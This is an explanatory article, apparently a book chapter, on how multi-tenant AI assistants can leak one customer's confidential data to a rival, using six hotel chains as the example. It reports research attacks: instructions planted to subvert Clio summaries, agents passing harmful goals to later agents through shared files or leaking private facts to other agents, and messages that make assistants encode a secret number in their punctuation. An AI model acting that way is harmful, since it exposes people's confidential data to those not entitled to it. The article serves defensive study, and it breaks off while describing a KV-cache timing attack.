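Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, compare the model's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from DP. The particularly low trivia score is to be expected from DP, since many facts appear in only a few places in the training data and the algorithm handles them much as it handles secrets.

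More computing power can narrow the gap. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how model size, computation and privacy trade off. For a fixed amount of computation, it is best to train a much smaller model than usual, with much larger batches. Sinha and McKenna add that raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds data or computation.

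Research in 2026 seems to have concentrated on private fine-tuning rather than on larger models trained privately from the start. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes programmers' code, and Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) presents a method for companies that fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. In September, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used VaultGemma as the privately pre-trained model in their study, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

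Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private pre-training, but it doesn't protect the pre-training data or remove anything the model has already memorized. These limits would be acceptable for the six hotels if the provider had pre-trained the model only on public text, but not if it had trained an earlier version on their contracts without DP.

Ramesh and colleagues found that private models also generate more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles from their titles. A second model split each answer into claims and checked them against the real article. On AI topics too recent for GPT-J's original training, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. GPT-J had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently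 learned nothing useful about those topics.

The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and private fine-tuning at ε = 16 on these topics was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the results by topic. Human reviewers found a larger difference. Among the more accurate articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private model's.

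Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the noise, which spreads the model's predictions over more possible words. A private assistant that hasn't learned the usual crew rate may therefore write €131 instead of stating that the rate is unknown. This answer would protect Cedar, but a hotel that relied on it could lose a contract.

### One sequence or one customer

An ε is hard to interpret unless the provider states the privacy unit, which is what the guarantee protects. VaultGemma's privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. Sinha and McKenna explain informally that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model essentially doesn't know it, but if many sequences contain information about it, the model can generally provide it.

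Suppose the provider fine-tunes the hotels' assistant with the same guarantee, and Cedar's files fill 1,000 sequences. A general rule called group privacy converts the guarantee for one unit into a guarantee for k units:

(ε, δ) for one unit gives (kε, δ × (eᵏᵋ − 1) / (eᵋ − 1)) for k units

For Cedar as a whole, ε is 1,000 × 2 = 2,000. Birch's odds can then change by a factor of up to e²⁰⁰⁰, a number with 869 digits, so the guarantee is meaningless. It already fails at 13 sequences, or about 10,000 words, because at VaultGemma's δ the second term then passes 1, and a δ of 1 allows any result.

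The guarantee may be too weak to protect even a single document. A contract that fills three sequences has an ε of 6, which would let Birch go from 50% to 99.8% certain that the provider had used it. Repetition also weakens the protection, because VaultGemma's training data could include a document up to seven times, and its guarantee counts each copy of a sequence as a separate unit.

Charles and colleagues worked out a tighter calculation for DP-SGD. Under it, ε at a fixed δ grows almost in proportion to the number of records, whereas under the general rule it can grow exponentially. This makes a large difference for a person with five or ten records, but the guarantee is still too weak for a customer with thousands.

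A model with an empty guarantee won't necessarily leak Cedar's data. DP-SGD with small units may well stop a model from memorizing a paragraph that appears once. But Cedar's €98 rate recurs in many of its documents, so the algorithm lets the model learn it as it would a widely shared fact.

Individuals vary widely in how much data they contribute. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counted the Enron emails by sender. Half of the senders had two records or fewer, but one had 5,049. At ε = 1 per record, a sender with two records has a total ε of 2, and the busiest sender has a total ε of 5,049. A hotel chain that uses an assistant every day will resemble the busiest sender much more than the typical one.

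### Protecting everything from one tenant

To give Cedar a meaningful guarantee, the provider has to treat all of a tenant's data as one privacy unit. Researchers call this user-level DP because the unit in their experiments is usually one person's data.

A provider can protect a whole tenant in two main ways. In the first, it keeps at most k records from each tenant, runs ordinary DP-SGD on them, and adds enough extra noise to protect all k together. In the second, it samples whole tenants instead of single records. At each step, it averages the gradients of some of each sampled tenant's records, clips each average to length at most C, and adds noise to the sum across tenants. Cedar's contribution to that sum then has length at most C, whether it supplied ten contracts or ten thousand.

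Both methods have drawbacks. The first requires a lot of noise if it keeps many records per tenant, but keeping few wastes data. Charles and colleagues found that the median number of records per tenant was a good limit, which was about 16 articles per publisher in a collection of news articles. The second method, sampling whole tenants, gave better results in most of their tests but requires organizing the training data differently.

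Chua and colleagues measured the loss of quality by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with 125 million weights on the Enron emails and on summaries of books. They protected all the emails from one sender or all the summaries of one book. The table shows perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The figures are for sampling whole tenants.

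| ε for each sender or book | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| No DP | 18.6 | 24.1 |

At ε = 1, the perplexity on emails was almost 80% higher than without DP. Even at ε = 8, which gives only a weak privacy guarantee, it was about 50% higher. The smaller increase for the book summaries may be misleading. The dataset covered only about 184 books, and raising ε from 0.5 to 8 made hardly any difference, possibly because the noise kept the model from learning much at any of these settings.

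Low perplexity also does not guarantee accuracy. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model but still made more false claims. A provider should therefore check whether the assistant gets contract terms right, as well as how well it predicts text.

The most encouraging results come from much larger groups. Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Even with each user's entire contribution protected, the fine-tuned model performed better than the original. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, conclude that the method is feasible and worthwhile.

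The same experiments also show that the method needs many tenants. The news dataset had too few publishers, only 8,759, so Charles and colleagues calculated ε for their main news results as if there had been 87,590. The actual publishers would have had weaker protection than those ε values indicate.

### Why six hotels are too few

A simple average shows why DP works so much better with many tenants. Suppose the assistant reports the average occupancy of n hotel chains, with each figure between 0 and 1. Changing one chain's figure can change the average by at most 1/n. To make the average private at a given ε, the provider can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of

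1 / (n × ε)

The scale is also the average size of the error. With six hotels at ε = 1, it is 0.17, or 17 percentage points, so if the true average is 70%, the assistant might easily report 53% or 87%. With six hundred hotels, the error is 0.0017, less than a fifth of a percentage point, which is too small to notice.

The noise also protects against the subtraction that can get around thresholds. If Birch knows the other five figures exactly, it can multiply the noisy average by six and subtract them, but multiplying makes the noise six times larger. The error in Birch's estimate of Cedar's figure is 1/ε, or 100 percentage points at ε = 1. The error would be the same with six hundred hotels, even if Birch had invented 598 of them.

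That is more protection than Cedar needs for this one number. The guarantee at ε = 1 has to cover the difference between an empty hotel and a full one. If Birch is only trying to tell whether Cedar's occupancy is 71% or 61%, the effective ε is just 0.1, so the published average could raise its certainty from 50% to at most 52.5%. At ε = 8, the error in the published average falls to 2.1 points, which might be good enough to use. Even if Birch knew all the other chains' figures, its error in estimating Cedar's would still be 12.5 points, and it could already guess to within ten points from public information. A single average can therefore be safe at an ε that would be worrying for a whole model.

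The protection weakens if the provider publishes a new average every week. At ε = 8 per week, the total ε after a year is 416. If Cedar's occupancy stayed roughly constant, Birch could average its 52 estimates and learn Cedar's usual level to within about 2.5 points. To keep the total at 8, the provider would have to add as much as 52 times more noise each week, or somewhat less with better privacy accounting, which would make the average useless again.

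Training a model is harder than publishing an average because the provider has to add noise to every weight. For a model with d weights, the noise has a total length of about σC√d. VaultGemma's σ was 0.61, so each step added noise of length 19,000C to a sum of gradients that could be as long as 518,000C. Suppose the hotels' provider trains an adapter with 20 million weights, treats each chain as one unit and uses the same σ. The six chains' clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 6C, while the noise has a length of about 2,700C, more than 450 times as long.

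This comparison makes the hotels' position look somewhat worse than it is, since random noise partly cancels out over many steps. But it also leaves out VaultGemma's advantage from sampling. VaultGemma used a tiny random fraction of its sequences in each step, which greatly reduced the noise it needed. A provider with only six hotels can't sample a tiny fraction of them, and if all six take part in every step, σ has to be much larger to keep ε low.

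More data from each hotel does little to help. *Learning discrete distributions* (2020) studies how many users it takes to estimate how often each of k categories occurs. With the standard methods, privacy requires roughly k / (ε × α) extra users, where α is the acceptable error, regardless of how much data each user supplies. For ten room types, an error of 0.1 and ε = 1, that is on the order of 100 extra hotels. In some cases, a better method can divide this number by the square root of the number of bookings per hotel.

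User-level DP is therefore most practical for products with huge numbers of users. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls it a natural fit for training across phones, because each phone already holds one person's data. Google has used this kind of training for its mobile keyboard. A provider with six hotel chains can't get the same result by training for longer or buying more computers.

### Answers, synthetic data and chat summaries

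A provider can add noise to the system's outputs instead of making the weights private. For answers, one way is to train a separate model on each chain's contracts and have the models vote on each token of a reply. The provider adds noise to the vote counts and outputs the token with the highest noisy count. Changing one chain's model can move one vote from one token to another, so the noise needs a scale of about 2/ε votes.

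Six hotels are too few for this as well. A 300-token letter at ε = 0.1 per token has a total ε of 30, which is far too high to guarantee much privacy. Even so, the noise at each token has a scale of 20 votes, when there are only six votes to count. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* proposes setting the noise according to how much the models disagree, under a different kind of guarantee from DP. That makes sense for standard clauses, on which all six models would agree anyway, but they would disagree on a detail like Cedar's crew rate.

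Synthetic data is made-up data that imitates real records. The provider trains a generator with DP, uses it to write artificial contracts, and can then train any number of models on them without further privacy loss. Google Research's *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* adds that staff can check the artificial records for errors by reading them, and can keep them for a long time. Google has used such data to train systems that detect unsafe content.

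The quality of artificial text can be very good for simple tasks. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Yelp reviews, then trained classifiers on the artificial reviews the models generated. For the large version of GPT-2, adding DP changed the classifiers' accuracy by only 0.008%. Without DP, the model reproduced planted canaries 80% of the time.

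But a classifier of restaurant reviews needs only patterns that thousands of people share, such as the words they use to describe a bad meal. If the provider protected each of the six chains as a whole, its generator would produce plausible hotel contracts with prices that bore little relation to the market. If it protected only single records, the artificial contracts could include Cedar's €98 because that figure appears repeatedly in Cedar's real documents.

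Chat summaries have fewer details to lose. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that produces the same kind of report as Anthropic's Clio. Clio relies on minimum group sizes and instructions to a model, whereas Urania's privacy guarantee doesn't depend on any model following instructions. The software sorts conversations into groups with a private clustering method, adds noise to each group's size, and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. It then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, counts them, and adds noise to the counts. A model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords without seeing the conversations.

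This makes the attack by Annamalai and colleagues on Clio much harder. An attacker can still surround a target's conversation with planted copies, but instructions in those copies can't make the final model reveal what the target wrote, because that model receives only keywords. The noise also hides whether the target's conversation brought the group up to the minimum size.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and compared the topics it found with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The total ε is the sum of the budgets for clustering, keyword counts, group sizes and the keyword list.

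| Total ε for one conversation | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups also fell, from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to about 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting, an ε of 5, is not very strict, since it would in theory let an attacker go from 50% to 99.3% certain. Because of the noise, an empty group can pass the size test, and the software then writes a summary of it from random keywords.

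A model that compared the remaining private summaries with the non-private ones preferred the private version 62% to 70% of the time. However, when it rated each summary by itself, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so neither described the conversations well.

Knop and Liu also tried to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, their attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version. They regard this as evidence of significantly stronger protection, but the attack barely worked even against the non-private version, so its lower score against Urania doesn't show much. The mathematical guarantee is better evidence, but it covers only one conversation. If Cedar's staff discuss the same planned price cut in 500 conversations, keywords about the cut could dominate a group. Liu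 and colleagues leave protecting a user's entire history as an open problem.

Another Google system does protect whole users. It combines a language model that labels each conversation, noisy counts of the labels, and sealed hardware that lets outsiders check how the software handles the data (*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, 2025). Google uses this technology to study AI features on people's devices (Lagzdin and Ramage, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, 2025). Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference give an ε of 1 per user for discovering new labels. That is a strong guarantee for one person, but if Cedar had 200 employees with an account each, the guarantee for the whole firm would weaken to an ε of 200.

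### What a rival may still learn

Differential privacy allows a model to learn anything that doesn't depend on any single unit of data. Suppose hundreds of hotels contribute to the assistant, and nearly all of them charge airlines between €95 and €101. A model with a strict tenant-level guarantee can learn that range, and Birch can then guess Cedar's €98 rate to within a few euros. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because Birch would have learned the same range if Cedar had never signed up.

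The safeguard has held if the test is whether Birch learns more than it could have without Cedar's data. But the guarantee compares a model trained on every hotel's data with one trained on every hotel's data except Cedar's, not with a world in which no hotel contributed. The provider can truthfully tell each hotel that joining makes almost no difference to its own privacy, even if the hotels together have given their competitors and customers an accurate picture of the market.

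DP also does not stop competitors from using that picture to raise prices. Suppose room rates range from €50 to €250 and the assistant publishes the average at ε = 1. The error is about €33 with six hotels, which makes the figure useless for setting prices, but only about 33 cents with six hundred. Every hotel below the average can then see almost exactly how far it could raise its rate, much as the meat processors did with Agri Stats' averages.

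## Separating customers' weights, documents and memory

Tenant isolation works as well with six tenants as with hundreds, whereas differential privacy needs hundreds before its noise becomes tolerable. The provider keeps Cedar's data out of every computation it does for Birch, so Birch gets the answers it would get if Cedar had never signed up. But Birch's assistant learns nothing from the other five chains, including things that none of them would mind sharing.

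Providers rarely isolate everything. They usually share the base model, which is by far the most expensive part, and separate whatever contains customers' data.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Birch's manager asks the assistant to draft an offer to an airline for 40 crew rooms a night. The service first has to identify which tenant is asking. It should get this from the manager's login and use ordinary code to pass it to every later step. If the model itself fills in the customer's name when it searches for documents, anyone who can add text to the model's input might get it to enter Cedar's name instead.

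The request then reaches the base model. No check can help here, because the separation between customers depends on what the provider put in the training data months earlier. If Cedar's contracts were included by mistake, all six chains are using a model that may have memorized them, and the provider has to retrain it or go back to an older version.

Next, the software loads Birch's adapter, the small set of extra weights trained on Birch's own files. Keeping customers' weights separate at this step depends on a table that matches tenants to adapters. If Birch's entry points to Cedar's adapter, the manager gets a model fine-tuned on Cedar's contracts, and €98 may appear in the draft with no sign of an error. The provider can correct the entry in a minute, but it can't recall drafts that Birch has already received.

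For documents, the provider can build a separate index for each chain or keep one shared index that records which chain owns each document. With separate indexes, a search run for Birch can return Cedar's files only if the software opens the wrong index. A shared index needs a filter on every search, and if a programmer leaves the filter out of even one, that search exposes all six chains' documents.

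The timing of the filter also matters. If it runs inside the search, Birch gets its own ten nearest documents. If the software fetches the ten nearest documents from everyone and then discards other chains' files, Birch may be left with two, which suggests that its rivals have written a lot on the subject. Filtering after the model has read the documents is too late, because the draft may already reflect Cedar's price.

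After replying, the assistant may save a note that Birch is offering airlines €102. The software has to record the owner when it saves the note, since later searches can only filter by the recorded owner. Even if customers' memories are separate, data can still leak if their agents can write to a common folder. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and turned off their memory. Some of the agents passed the goals to later agents through shared files.

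Finally, the service logs the request so that engineers can trace faults. A log may contain the whole prompt, including any documents the software pasted into it, and staff often search all customers' logs with the same tools. Even if a provider separates everything else, an error report can still show one customer's text to another.

### Attacks on an isolated system

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system much like this one. Its tenants were three departments of a simulated company, each with its own copy of the model, document store and confidential files. When one department asked for another's salaries, budgets or algorithms, the models revealed nothing. This was expected, because a model can't reveal a file that is in neither its weights nor its context window.

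The attacks that worked bypassed the model. Zhang and colleagues tried 35 times to get into the departments' databases with guessed or leaked passwords, and succeeded twice. They also found another department's data in 2 of the 20 log entries that one department could see. Both samples are small, and even if the 20 entries were typical, the true rate for log entries could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

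The system was also supposed to destroy each conversation after use. Files remained on the user's computer in 3 of 30 trials in which the program crashed, and data remained on the server in 4 of 30 trials with network or server faults. The user's program sent its deletion request only once, so if the connection failed at that moment, the server never received it. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.75% for deletion, but that figure includes a test of whether someone could capture the screen, which deletion can't prevent.

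### Everyone who will read the answer

The checks described so far test whether the person making the request may see the data. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, because other people may read the answer. Under their rule, a model may use data from its training or its context window only if every recipient of the output is allowed to see that data. If Cedar's manager asks for a reply to Birch and copies in the airline, a document may enter the context window only if all three may read it.

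The same rule applies to training, so a user may use a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document in its fine-tuning data. Bhatt and colleagues find the permitted models by drawing a graph with documents on one side and users on the other, with a line wherever a user may read a document. A model is safe if everyone allowed to use it has a line to every document in its fine-tuning data. Adding documents gives the model more information but usually reduces the number of people who may use it.

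Finding the combination with the most lines is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own files, uses a shortcut. It treats each existing access list as a possible group, collects the documents the whole group can read, and adds anyone else who can read all of them. It then picks the group with the most lines.

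For the six hotel chains, the graph has six nearly separate parts. The provider can build one model for each chain, or one shared model trained only on documents that all six may read, such as the airline's standard form.

A consultant who works for both Cedar and Elm is a harder case. She may read both chains' contracts, so the assistant may compare them for her private use. But when she asks it to draft advice to Elm, an ordinary check of her login would still let it use Cedar's contract. Bhatt and colleagues' rule would prevent this because Elm will read the advice. She would also have to switch models to draft the advice, since a model fine-tuned on both chains' files could help with her private comparison but not with anything sent to Elm.

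The rule works only if the assistant can identify the readers in advance. If the consultant asks for "a note on crew rates" and forwards it to Elm a week later, the assistant will have had no reason to leave out Cedar's data. The service could label the note as containing both chains' data and refuse to send it to anyone who isn't allowed to see both, but she could still retype it and send it.

Bhatt and colleagues would allow a draft to include a document that the recipient may not see, if the user reviews each draft and consents. That is reasonable when the documents are the user's own. Here the contract is Cedar's, so Cedar would have to agree, and competition law might forbid the exchange anyway. Software also cannot make the consultant forget the €98 rate. Agri Stats employees who advised several competing meat processors had the same conflict. Cedar can avoid it only through the terms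 on which it hires her.

An access rule also depends on accurate access lists. In 2024, some companies that used Microsoft's Copilot discovered that employees could read personnel files and chief executives' emails through it. The companies had set their permissions too loosely, and the assistant made the files much easier to find. Bhatt and colleagues leave incorrect and changing permissions to future work. Changes are especially hard to apply to a fine-tuned model. If the consultant stops working for Cedar in June, the provider can immediately remove Cedar's documents from her searches, but it has to withdraw any model trained on them.

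When two people have no fine-tuned model in common, the system uses a public one. Cedar's staff would therefore lose the benefit of their own model whenever they wrote to someone outside Cedar.

### Weights that the provider can switch off

Private adapters are the simplest way to separate weights, but they become harder to use when one user has access to several sets of data. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes three solutions. The provider can activate the relevant adapters for each user, merge them into one, or train a new adapter on the combined data. The third option could require 63 adapters to cover every combination of six hotel chains, but in practice the provider would need only one for each chain and one for each combination that a consultant serves.

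*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes using secret keys to choose the adapter instead. Each organization has its own key, which the software turns into a special token. A small trained network recognizes the token and sends the request to a single adapter. This leaves the base model unchanged and records each choice. But a trained network can make mistakes that a lookup table can't, so for six known customers a table tied to the login seems safer.

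Some researchers doubt that separating weights is practical. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that private knowledge and general ability are too entangled to divide without making the model worse. It instead proposes adjusting the model's internal calculations during each answer to match the user's permissions. The objection is a good one for a model that has already trained on every customer's files, but it is weaker for adapters trained separately from the start, because they already keep each customer's private knowledge separate. Adjusting the calculations also leaves Cedar's contract in the weights used to answer Birch, so it can make a leak less likely but can't rule one out.

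Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, measured how separation affects performance in a larger system. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several smaller networks called experts. Developers normally train all the experts together. With FlexOlmo, each data owner takes a copy of a public model, freezes its weights, adds one new expert and trains that expert on its own data. The owner then shares the expert but not the data. The router has one row of numbers for each expert, so anyone running the model can remove an owner's contribution by deleting that owner's expert and the corresponding row.

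Shi and colleagues combined a public model with experts trained on mathematics, code and educational text, and compared the combined model with models trained on all the data together.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, without extra router training | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with extra router training | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
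| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

Separate training therefore scored 3.7 points lower than joint training on the same data, though the joint model also used twice as much computation. FlexOlmo takes more computation to run. In a later test, a version with three active experts scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary model, but needed 2.5 times as much computation for each answer.

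Because of the extra router training, an expert can't be removed quite as cleanly. Each owner selects public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developers use all the selections to adjust the whole router. If Cedar later withdrew its expert, the router's other rows would still reflect the documents it selected. The trace is probably tiny, but a provider could avoid it by skipping this training, which would lower the score by 1.1 points.

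An expert can also leak its training data while it is switched on. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampled ten continuations of each. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included, 1.6% from a model trained on the mathematics data alone, and 0.1% from a model that had never seen the data. They recommend training experts with differential privacy if the data are sensitive.

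To isolate Cedar, the provider has to switch off Cedar's expert whenever anyone else asks a question, which leaves Birch with the public expert and its own. Those two may be enough. The model trained only on mathematics scored 50.4 on mathematics, almost the same as FlexOlmo's 50.7, although it averaged only 42.5 across all the tasks. But the experts in these tests covered different subjects, whereas six hotel chains would all contribute data on the same one. The tests don't measure how much Birch would lose by going without the other five chains' contracts.

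### Cleaning and labeling a shared memory

Some services deliberately share memory between users, so that an agent doesn't have to solve the same problem twice, and try to remove or label whatever is private. Yang and colleagues, who found that one user's harmless remarks changed most of the later answers to others, also tried cleaning the memory. Before the system saved an interaction, a language model rewrote it to remove the user's personal conventions, or saved nothing if it couldn't separate them from the rest.

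On a simulated office chat system, cleaning reduced the share of changed answers from 57% to 6%. It was much less effective for an agent that searched two hospital databases, where the share fell from 71% to 33% on one and from 60% to 41% on the other. That agent's memory contained program code as well as text. Cleaning removed the sentence saying that "last year" meant the past twelve months but left the same rule in the code, and the agent copied the code for the next user.

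Many of these errors would be hard to notice. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures on one of the hospital databases were wrong answers rather than missing ones. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and newer models may copy less blindly. But a pricing formula saved from Cedar's session could still contain the planned rate of €165 after the software had deleted Cedar's name and every sentence about the price cut.

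Labels don't reliably keep users apart either. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), researchers labeled each stored preference with the user it came from and told the agent to treat other users' preferences only as weak hints. Agents still sometimes followed the wrong person's preference, such as one for a hot drink or a business-class flight. A label is useful when software uses it to withhold the entry, but much less useful when the model sees the entry and has to judge whether to ignore it.

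A service can't rely on one list of private subjects, because people disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* uses real survey responses to decide which facts each invented user wants to protect, so the private subjects vary between users.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether separate agents would do better. They gave each team member an agent that could see only that person's information, and let the agents message one another. Across eight models and two ways of organizing the messages, between 10% and 34% of the facts that a person was not supposed to see still reached that person's agent in at least one of three runs, because another agent passed them on.

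In a further test, the agents of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a shared memory alongside their private ones. They did their tasks better but also saved private facts where everyone could read them. Exposure to the wrong people rose from 15–28%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy, to 36–50%.

In a system with a single agent for everyone, filtering the information the agent gathered reduced its use of inappropriate facts from 25% to 6%, but the agent then found only 75% to 78% of the facts it needed, down from 97%. Gupta et al. studied coworkers with common goals, who have good reasons to share a memory despite these problems. Six competing hotel chains don't have those reasons, and keeping their memories in separate stores would avoid the trade-off.

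### Software faults at real services

In the best-known data leaks at AI services, ordinary software seems to have sent one customer's data to another. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that ChatGPT used to communicate with a cache. If someone canceled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next person whose request used that connection.

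The same fault may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that data from the cache belonged to the user who requested it. The fault was outside the language model, so no change to the model's training would have prevented it.

In January 2025 the accounting software company Sage briefly suspended its assistant, Sage Copilot. The Register reported that a customer had asked for a list of recent invoices and received information from other customers' accounts. Sage described the issue as minor and said it had exposed no invoices, but did not explain the cause in detail. The fault was most likely in the software that fetched the records, since a model could hardly have memorized other companies' recent business during training.

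Asana, which makes project management software, had a similar problem a few months later. In May 2025 it launched a service that let AI assistants read its customers' projects. In June it discovered that a flaw in the service's logic could expose one organization's data to users at another. Asana took the service offline for nearly two weeks and notified about 1,000 customers. Here too, a model that worked correctly could still have passed on another customer's data if the faulty service supplied it.

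Researchers documented two subtler faults in 2026, both in software that stores agents' memories. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that divided each customer's agents into groups and allowed only trusted agents to read other groups' entries. On 30 May, an agent without enough trust requested another group's entry by its ID number and received it. The service had correctly identified the agent, but for requests by ID number it checked only that the entry belonged to the same customer. The developers fixed the fault the next day, and 36 further attempts failed. The fault never exposed one customer's data to another, but it could have let Cedar's front desk read notes meant for its finance department.

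The second fault could have exposed any user's notes. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes software that extracted facts from conversations and saved them separately. When a user called Alice mentioned a meeting, the software saved the fact without an owner, and it treated such entries as available to everyone. The developers caught this before it affected any outside user and fixed it with one line of code. A safer design would hide entries with no owner from everyone. Alice would then notice that her assistant had forgotten the meeting and report it, whereas nobody is likely to report a fact that has quietly become public.

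If Birch finds €98 in a draft, it can't tell whether the cause is faulty software or a model that memorized Cedar's contract. The provider can tell if it recorded which adapter, documents and notes the request used. If any of them came from Cedar, the software is at fault, and engineers can repair it and repeat the request to confirm. If none did, the price came from the weights or is a coincidence. A leak from the weights is harder to fix, because the same request may produce a harmless answer a hundred times before the price appears again. These records add to the logs the provider has to protect, but they can contain the documents' ID numbers instead of their text.

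### When Cedar's own assistant answers Birch

Tenant isolation keeps Cedar's data within Cedar's own account, but Cedar's assistant may also write to people outside that account. Suppose the assistant answers Cedar's mail, and Birch asks whether Cedar could take 30 of its guests during the trade fair. The assistant looks up Cedar's occupancy and replies. Every tenant check passes even though the reply goes to a rival, because the assistant is using Cedar's data on Cedar's behalf.

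Telling the assistant to keep the occupancy secret may not be enough, as the number-guessing attack by Fairoze and colleagues showed. Their further experiments support the idea that models give a secret away by avoiding its digits. When the context window contained several numbers of the same length, the attack could recover only the one the model had to protect. Models that avoided their secret more strongly also tended to leak more, although this mostly reflects a large gap between the leaky models and two resistant ones.

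Milder instructions don't reliably help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked under every wording. Cedar can't solve the problem by leaving out the instruction either, because an assistant that hasn't been told the figure is secret may give it to Birch.

An attacker can also make the model encode a secret in its reply. Fairoze and colleagues put a nine-digit US Social Security number in a personal assistant's files, then sent messages designed to make the assistant encode each digit in its punctuation. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus almost always wrote the number out in plain text as well, which a simple filter could catch, but Gemini never wrote it out.

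The attacks on unrelated answers also take less work per company as the number of targets grows, because Birch would have to train its decoder only once and could then use it against every company whose assistant runs on the same model.

According to Fairoze and colleagues, a real defense would make the model's replies nearly the same whatever the secret is. They think training could achieve this for a short number but don't know how it would work for secrets in ordinary prose. Under Bhatt and colleagues' simpler rule, the software should keep Cedar's occupancy out of the context window whenever the assistant writes to Birch, because Birch isn't allowed to see that figure. But then the assistant can't say whether Cedar has room for the guests.

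Cedar could let an ordinary program check the occupancy and pass the model only the conclusion, such as "yes, 30 rooms". Gupta and colleagues found that agents shared much less inappropriate information when they received a cleaned version of each fact with a note about what was private. They caution that somebody must decide in advance what is appropriate for each task, which Cedar could probably do for a routine question about spare rooms.

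Even then, Birch learns from a truthful "yes" that Cedar has at least 30 empty rooms, and it can ask again about a larger group. If Cedar's assistant answers truthfully for groups of any size, each answer can halve the range of possible occupancy rates, so seven answers can narrow it to less than one percentage point. To prevent this, Cedar has to limit how many of these questions its assistant answers for a rival, or set aside a fixed number of rooms in advance and offer only those.

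## Leaks through shared caches and response times

If the server shares its cache between customers, Birch can also learn about Cedar's business without communicating with Cedar's assistant, by measuring how quickly its own assistant starts to reply.

Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, the key and the value, which it needs to process later tokens. Servers store these lists in a key-value (KV) cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token of the reply. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, so the server can compute them once and use them for both.

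The second reply then starts sooner because the model has less text to process first. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured a saving of 68 milliseconds when 1,024 tokens were already in the cache and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096. Reuse doesn't change what the reply says, so a filter that scans replies for private text can't detect this leak.

vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, looks for matches in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a short code computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's code:

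hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

Two blocks therefore match only if everything before them matches too. The formula does not depend on who sent the text, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out, so Birch's prompt can match Cedar's.

### A contract in which only the price differs

Suppose an airline sends every hotel chain the same 5,000-token contract, with a blank for the nightly rate near the top. Cedar's manager fills in €98, pastes the contract into the assistant and asks for a summary. Birch has the same contract and wants to know Cedar's rate.

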